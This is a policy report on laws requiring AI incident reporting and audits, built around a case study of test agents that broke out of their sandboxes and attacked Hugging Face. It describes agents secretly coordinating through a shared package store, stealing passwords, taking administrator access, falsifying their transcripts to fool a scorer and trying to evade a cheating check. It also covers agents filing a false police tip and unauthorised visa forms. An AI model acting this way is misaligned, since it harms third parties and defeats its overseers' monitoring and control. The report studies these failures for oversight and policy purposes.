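# Auditing deployed AI systems and disclosing their failures: what the law requires and where it falls short

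## What counts as an AI incident and what counts as an audit

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or breaks the limits people have set for it. An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. In the past few years, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have required some companies to tell a public authority when their AI systems fail in certain ways, and some to pay an independent auditor to check them. Of the three American state laws on the most powerful models, California's has applied since 1 January 2026, while New York's and Illinois's reporting duties start on 1 January 2027.

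### Why the law requires disclosure

The argument for compulsory disclosure begins with the fact that a company may hold all the evidence of a failure. If an AI model tries to switch off its own monitoring during an internal task, the only trace may be in the company's logs, and nobody outside will know to ask for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that public information about these systems rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other settings, or whether the company softened or left out bad findings. Some companies let outside experts look further under private contracts, but the companies keep a good deal of influence over when the work happens, what it covers and what is made public.

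Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. Companies may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where no customer can test them, and they already withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. More capable models may also underperform on purpose in tests. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that stand to gain from wider auditing because they test, certify or insure AI systems. This is a reason to be cautious about the remedy they propose, but there is less reason to doubt their description of the problem, which state legislators share.

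In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It also found that prompt reports let the government respond while a danger is still emerging. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of this almost word for word.

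*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad policy, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. California responded by making companies produce evidence first. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions, but it gives public bodies some power to check their claims.

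Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely only on companies to examine themselves. A developer cannot foresee everything its system will do once people outside the company use it, and the staff who judge whether a system is safe to release are employed by a business that profits from releasing it. They point to tests in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

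Competitors and users also have an interest in disclosure, because competitors can repeat a failure that a developer keeps to itself. *Name it to tame it*, an article published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that governments can write better rules once they know how often each type of failure occurs.

There are good reasons not to publish everything about an incident. A full account of how a model's safeguards failed could serve as instructions for the next attacker, and companies have real trade secrets. The state laws therefore require companies to report incidents to an authority but exempt those reports from public records disclosure. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) notes this exemption in California's law.

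### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD, where Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They sort events by whether harm has happened or only might. An incident, in their sense, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

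- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

A supermarket chain might use software that ranks job applicants and marks down anyone with a gap in employment. The software might then reject mothers returning to work far more often than other people with the same skills. If that breaks discrimination law, it is an incident, even though nobody was physically hurt and the software worked as designed.

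A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. The customer has doubts, asks the pharmacist and takes the right amount. Safety engineers want to hear about such cases because the chatbot's advice is equally bad whether or not the customer follows it.

An example of a hazard is a small firm that has an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by operating other software) tidy its customer records, and gives it a password that would also let it delete all of them. For months the agent deletes nothing that it should keep. Somebody has to go looking to find the problem with the password, whereas the chatbot's bad advice has a date and a transcript. Perset and Aranda also count near misses as hazards.

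The OECD terms are broad in other ways. They cover harm that arises before release, such as when a developer breaches copyright by training a model on protected material. They also cover misuse, whether deliberate or not, and use for a purpose the developer never intended. Many small incidents can together amount to a serious one.

The OECD's definition of an incident is narrow in a way that matters for agents, because it requires harm. Suppose the agent in the example uses its password to open a payroll folder that the firm had told it to leave alone, and nobody is harmed. The OECD's definition makes this only a hazard. It is still an incident in the wider sense given at the start, because the system has broken a limit, but an operator who records only harm will miss it.

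Legal definitions are much narrower. California, New York and Illinois require reports of a "critical safety incident". Most forms of this involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, but the term also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. The EU's "serious incident" requires an actual harmful outcome, which can include a breach of fundamental rights. The state definitions would therefore not cover the rejected applicants in the supermarket example, but the EU's might.

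### Testing, auditing and investigating

People use the word "audit" for at least three kinds of work.

Testing a model, which specialists usually call evaluation, means measuring what it does. A tester might give the record-tidying agent a thousand practice tasks and count how often it opens a folder it should not. The result applies to one version of one system under the test conditions, and a later update can make it out of date.

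A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it was required to do or had promised to do. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It may include tests and what they call verification, which is checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about the amount of computing power behind a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, describe any material departures, assess the company's internal controls in detail and explain the methods used. The lead auditor must sign the report. A clean report means that the company followed its procedures, not that its model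 is safe, and a company with poor paperwork may still have a harmless model.

Investigating a failure means working out what happened on one occasion and why. The investigator starts from an outcome, such as a deleted customer database, and works backwards through logs, instructions and software versions. Evidence is lost quickly because developers naturally respond to a fault by fixing it. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a company that has reported a serious incident must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

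The label alone does not show which of these has taken place. New York City's Local Law 144, a 2021 ordinance on automated hiring tools, requires a "bias audit" that is closer to a test by the distinctions above. It consists largely of calculating how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group.

Audits also differ by who performs them. A third-party auditor is independent of the company it audits, even though that company usually pays for the audit. Illinois allows the company to pay the auditor but forbids making the payment depend on the findings. It also forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other.

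### Developers, providers and deployers

Several companies often stand between a model and the person it affects. For example, one company, the developer, trains a general language model. A software firm builds an applicant-ranking product on that model and sells it under its own name. A supermarket chain then buys the product and uses it to choose staff.

Under EU law, the software firm is a provider. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The company that trained the model is the model's provider. The supermarket is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither.

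American state law divides the field differently. In California, New York and Illinois, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others, so the party that deploys is normally the developer, not the customer. Those states' laws cover frontier developers, which train "frontier models". A frontier model is a general model whose training, including later adjustments, takes more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

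Because the companies divide the work, they also hold different evidence. The developer has access to the model's inner workings and its own test results, while the supermarket knows whom it turned away. The software firm in the middle may have neither kind of evidence until a customer complains. This helps to explain why the European time limits can run from when either the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of an incident.

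### Open models, closed models and levels of access

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and study it. With a closed model, only the developer has the weights, the training data and the internal records. Most of the difficulty in auditing concerns closed models, but open weights don't reveal how the company trained the model or why it judged the release safe.

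Black-box access, the most limited kind, lets an outside tester send inputs and read outputs, much as a paying customer does. White-box access lets a tester inspect the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. A developer might also grant something in between, such as a version without the usual safeguards or the probabilities behind each word of an answer. Deeper access generally lets testers find more.

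Access to a company is separate from access to its model. An auditor who has all of a model's weights still cannot tell from them who approved its release or who objected. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. Illinois gives auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company may restrict copying and note-taking or require auditors to read documents on its premises.

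### The main regimes compared

The table adds New York City's hiring ordinance and the EU's Digital Services Act, both of which require audits but impose no general duty to report AI failures. The law firm Cooley cites the Digital Services Act as a forerunner of the Illinois audit rule. The table also splits the EU AI Act in two, because that law treats high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or border control, separately from general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

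| Regime | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report | Outside audit required? | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | No | 1 January 2026 |
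| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that one occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | No | 1 January 2027 |
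| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; for audits, large frontier developers only | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | Yes, every year | Reporting: 1 January 2027. Audits: 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later |
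| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incident | 15 days from awareness at the latest; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | No yearly audit; a conformity assessment before sale, by an outside body for some systems | Article 73: 2 August 2026. High-risk rules: 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) or 2 August 2028 (systems within regulated products) |
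| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | 2 August 2025 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Use of an automated tool for hiring or promotion | Audit no more than one year before use | The public, through a summary on the employer's website | Yes | 1 January 2023; enforcement from 5 July 2023 |
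| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Designation by the European Commission | Audit at least once a year; publication within three months of receiving the auditor's report | European Commission and the national coordinator, then the public | Yes | Late August 2023 for the first designated services |

Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the whole Illinois law, but the statute sets that date for the safety framework and the audit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the law takes effect in two stages, with most provisions starting on 1 January 2027. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill, also gives the 2027 date.

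The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Provisions that it did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The reporting duty in Article 73 kept that date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define those systems. On the most natural reading, few if any providers will have to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

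## Finding a failure and establishing what happened

Before a company can report a failure, somebody has to notice it. The company then has to stop the harm, keep the records, work out which agent did what, reconstruct the order of events, find the cause and tell the people affected. These tasks conflict, because shutting the system down quickly can destroy evidence, but delaying the shutdown can let the harm spread.

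The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a detailed technical report, and three outside researchers published their own detailed account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

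### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can use a given software flaw to break into a program. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept the agent away from the internet and from other agents, but the sandboxes shared a store of software packages called Artifactory.

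Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and the benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40% were impossible. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found that they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July.

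Agents also used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent made a Hugging Face server return confidential data. By that afternoon another agent was running its own commands inside the company's systems. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

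The attack faded partly by luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the outside investigators never learned why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, when OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked anyone.

The table shows who disclosed what. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's report, but 29 July and 5 August come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

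| Date in 2026 | Who | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI | A flaw in Artifactory, to JFrog, the company that makes it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | That it had suffered a security incident, to the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI | That its agents were probably involved, to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | That its agents were responsible, to the public |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical post-mortem with evidence from its systems |
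| 5 August | OpenAI | The message board and its beginnings in May, at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues | The two full reports |

OpenAI also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

### Detecting and containing the failure

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

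This continued until the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

So the alarms worked better than the decisions that followed. The repairs OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July were all to the software, and none dealt with the agents' habit of attacking anything that kept them from a passing score. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although the responders of 27 June had already found one.

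On 19 July, an alert triggered by agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure finally led the company to discover its role in the Hugging Face incident. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside service. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

OpenAI now has other models read its agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But a failure is easier to catch when you already know what it looks like, and the outside investigators had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards. They did look for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between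 three and six briefly considered it.

Containment was also slow. The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and created an administrator account for themselves. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on the family of research models behind most of the attack, but it later found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. A company cannot switch off a model quickly without knowing everywhere it is running. OpenAI says it is building tools to find and stop test runs across the whole company.

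### Preserving the records

When OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory offline on 5 July, it followed good practice by keeping a copy of the storage. But the rebuilt service started empty, and Wijk and colleagues never saw the messages that agents had posted between 26 June and 6 July. They received one transcript from before the rebuild and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

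The investigators had a fuller record of the later message board, but OpenAI copied it only on 20 July. By then agents had administrator rights over the machines that held it, so they could have changed or deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but did not see any succeed. They thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board much, though they could not rule it out. An earlier copy, kept where the agents could not reach it, would have shown whether they had.

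Some records disappeared without any tampering. Sandboxes sometimes reset themselves and erased an agent's most recent work, so the investigators lost perhaps 3 to 4% of the activity they wanted. Other transcripts break off early.

The agents also falsified some entries. They built tools that made a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and shared them on the board. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All of these were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned a particular word returned a made-up one. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the investigators admit that more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

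OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the outside findings. It may be that nobody edited the logs afterward, and they accurately recorded results that were already false when they arrived. Either way, the logs would mislead an investigator, who can guard against this by checking a transcript against records the agent cannot influence, such as network traffic captured on another machine.

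### Working out which agent did what

Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but did not know that OpenAI's agents were behind it, and OpenAI did not know whom the agents had attacked. The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI reported the passwords it had found to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents stored their files.

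Tracing actions to individual agents was harder. OpenAI had originally given many agents the same login for Artifactory, so the login alone was not enough to tell them apart. On the rebuilt service, an agent could post under any name. Agents mostly kept to one name each, but at least one impersonated another by accident. On 13 July, some agents began attaching cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who had written them, but only 429 messages were signed by the end of that day.

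Wijk and colleagues therefore worked backwards from 100 randomly chosen messages, using an AI system to search the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one. The system found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

An earlier version of the test, run when the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, indicated that they were seeing roughly 30% of the activity. Those transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and without the test they might have looked like a reasonable sample. This result led OpenAI to assemble a larger set of transcripts, which also helped the investigators correct a mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in a joint project, but it was actually part of an agent's name.

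Even perfect records would not have identified a single culprit. About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. One agent started the board, another found the passwords, a third broke into the servers, and others handed out work. The busiest coordinator issued only about a tenth of all assignments. It makes more sense to ask what allowed hundreds of agents to work together than which of them was to blame.

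### Reconstructing events and finding the cause

The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and finished, but not when it took each action. The investigators found moments when an agent had checked the time and estimated the other times from those. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. This is accurate enough to establish the order of events over days, but it may not show which of two agents acted first.

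Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so nobody could have read all the material in the time available. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with an estimated $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they warned this could weaken the investigation.

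The AI assistants made some ordinary errors. One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to point out that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have. Using a different developer's model for some of the checks would have reduced this risk.

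The two reports also disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of meeting on the board, the agents could already generate the correct flag for any task. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that check worked. OpenAI was not running the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

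Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence on this point because they traced the attack through the agents' own messages and reasoning. The agents' motive matters for prevention. Hiding the answers better might have stopped the agents if they had been after the answers, but agents that already have the answers and want to disguise how they got them will keep looking for information about the scorer.

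OpenAI is the only source of evidence on the deeper causes. It found that training had sometimes rewarded the same sort of behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Over one of the research model's training runs, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often, and their unauthorised messages to each other became more serious. Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

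This explanation is plausible and fits the pattern well, but the evidence is still only a correlation. To show that the training caused the behaviour, someone would have to train a similar model without the suspect tasks and see whether the behaviour went away. OpenAI ran a different experiment, giving models the instructions and software that surround its commercial products. This could reduce their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, so the test conditions mattered a great deal, whatever effect the training had.

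Human decisions are the least explored part of the story. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) complained that OpenAI's report left most of his main questions unanswered and showed little reflection on the company's decision-making or safety culture. OpenAI concedes some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

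### How far the outside investigation could go

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, rather than the two originally planned, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They took no payment apart from the computing credit. OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Some press accounts, including Forlini's, give it as 7 to 13 July, the dates that nearly all the data came from.

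The parties agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement left out:

- the earlier incidents during training;
- the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July;
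- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards;
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to put things right;
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had cut anything important without the report disclosing it, and they stated that it had not. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than a hundred. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

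Critics argue that these terms ruled out a real inquiry. OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and could edit the report. It could also decline to invite the same investigators back. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. Some critics want investigators to have the power to examine a serious failure without the company's consent, as crash investigators do.

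Wijk and colleagues concede much of this. They write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI gave them more data when they asked for it, let them question nine researchers in some depth and invited them back twice. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent.

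Both sides have a point, because they are judging different things. The investigation was strong as a reconstruction of what the agents did over about a week. The investigators measured the gaps in their work and reached conclusions that were awkward for OpenAI, notably on falsified records. But it was not an inquiry into the company. None of the seven questions covers the 27 June decision to let the run continue, even though that decision falls within the agreed dates.

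METR's own standard for such work is considerably higher. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a post METR published soon after the breach became public. According to the post, an investigation should first establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It should then trace the behaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would address them. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that the basic facts could be published sooner after a narrower first inquiry.

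| Access METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as training was out of scope |
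| Retraining without parts of the data, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

By this measure the August report was a good first inquiry, but the root-cause investigation has not happened yet. The question about a wider pattern also deserves an answer. In a May 2026 report, METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of those agents had tried to hide what they had done.

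### Telling those affected

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the intrusion, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's systems. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and contacted the FBI. It helps to distinguish the time a company takes to discover a failure from the time it then takes to notify the people affected. In this case, almost all of the delay was in discovery.

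Two failures that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show how much time can pass between a failure, its discovery and its disclosure. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model posed as someone with information and sent the police a false tip. Anthropic and the police both confirmed this to Viviani, who reported it in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic discovered the false tip in late September, about ten weeks after it was sent, and notified the police in October.

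Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes a news agency report that Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Software that scans for "destructive" actions could easily miss a short message typed into a public form, even though a false tip can waste detectives' time and hurt a grieving family.

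The other failure involved 20 visa applications on a live US State Department website. Anthropic's agents filed one in May and 19 in August, and officials had processed none of them when the company found out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the agents filed the incomplete forms after their practice environments failed to load. A break-in tends to trigger the victim's alarms, but an incomplete form filed by an agent looks like any other, so the developer may be the only party able to recognise it as an AI failure.

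It can be hard to say when a company discovered a failure. OpenAI learned on 27 June that agents were misusing Artifactory, on 5 July that they had taken control of it, and on 20 July that they had probably attacked another company. Whether the breach was reportable, and which of these dates would start a legal deadline, depends on how each law defines the event. None of the reporting deadlines runs from the failure itself, so a company that reviews its agents' logs only every three months could meet a 72-hour deadline and still report a failure about three months after it happened.

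## Deciding whether a failure must be reported under California, New York and Illinois law

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable failure in almost the same words. A compliance officer must decide whether the law covers the model and the company, whether the event fits one of four categories, when the company knew enough for the deadline to start, and what to write in the report. Most failures fit none of the categories, because three of the four require actual harm.

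Only California's reporting duty was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027, so a developer might have to report a similar breach in 2027 in all three states.

### Does the law reach the model and the company?

Besides being large, a frontier model must have learned from a broad data set, produce general output and adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model built only to predict the shapes of proteins would probably fall outside the law, however much computing power was used to train it.

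The company should also keep a running total of computing operations, because later adjustments to a model count toward the 10^26 threshold and can push the model over it.

In California and New York, a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model, if it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The model itself is harder to classify at that stage, because the laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that number. If it malfunctions halfway through its first training run, the company could argue that the model does not yet count as a frontier model.

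A business that downloads someone else's large model and makes small changes to it probably isn't a frontier developer, because it hasn't used enough computing power itself to qualify.

Frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents whatever their revenue. The $500 million revenue threshold determines who must publish a safety framework and, in California and Illinois, who faces civil penalties for failing to report. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the breach, mistakenly describes the threshold as applying to the state's whole law. A smaller frontier developer must still report, even though the state cannot fine it under this law.

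According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too, provided it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly there.

### The four categories

A critical safety incident is any one of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, that results in death or bodily injury;
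- harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" comes about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- certain cases in which a frontier model deceives its own developer.

This definition appears in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. New York adopted the same four categories in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), and Illinois adopted them in SB 315.

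A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster on a set scale. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model would also have to be doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
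- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Property can be intangible, so destroyed data could count toward the billion dollars, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

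These thresholds produce odd results. A loss of control that breaks one person's wrist is reportable. But if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt, and by then it might be impossible to trace the injury back to the theft.

California's law has a second, wider definition of the same term in its chapter on whistleblowers. In that definition, the weights category also includes damage to property, and the models do not have to be frontier models. The wider definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, but it does not expand the company's duty to report.

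The deception category is the only one that does not require harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

None of the three laws defines "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control". Deceptive techniques count only if the model uses them against the developer, so the false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police would not count, whatever the model's size.

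### Testing the Hugging Face breach

The table sets the known facts against each category.

| Category | What fits | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Agents got into private systems and took code and passwords | Access to a frontier model's weights; death or injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by agents that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
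| Loss of control | Agents left their test environment, and on 19 July responders took more than five hours to begin stopping them | Death or injury |
| Deception | Agents falsified some of their own records during a test of hacking, not of deception | Whether this subverted OpenAI's controls or monitoring; whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk |

The first three are straightforward. The breach involved two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but caused far less damage than the definition requires.

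Deception is harder to judge. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered this question in July, when little was public beyond the two companies' announcements. They thought the breach might meet one or more of the conditions, but were far less sure that it met all of them.

Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task, rather than deceiving OpenAI. At the time, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt has since partly answered that question by finding false entries in at least 96 transcripts.

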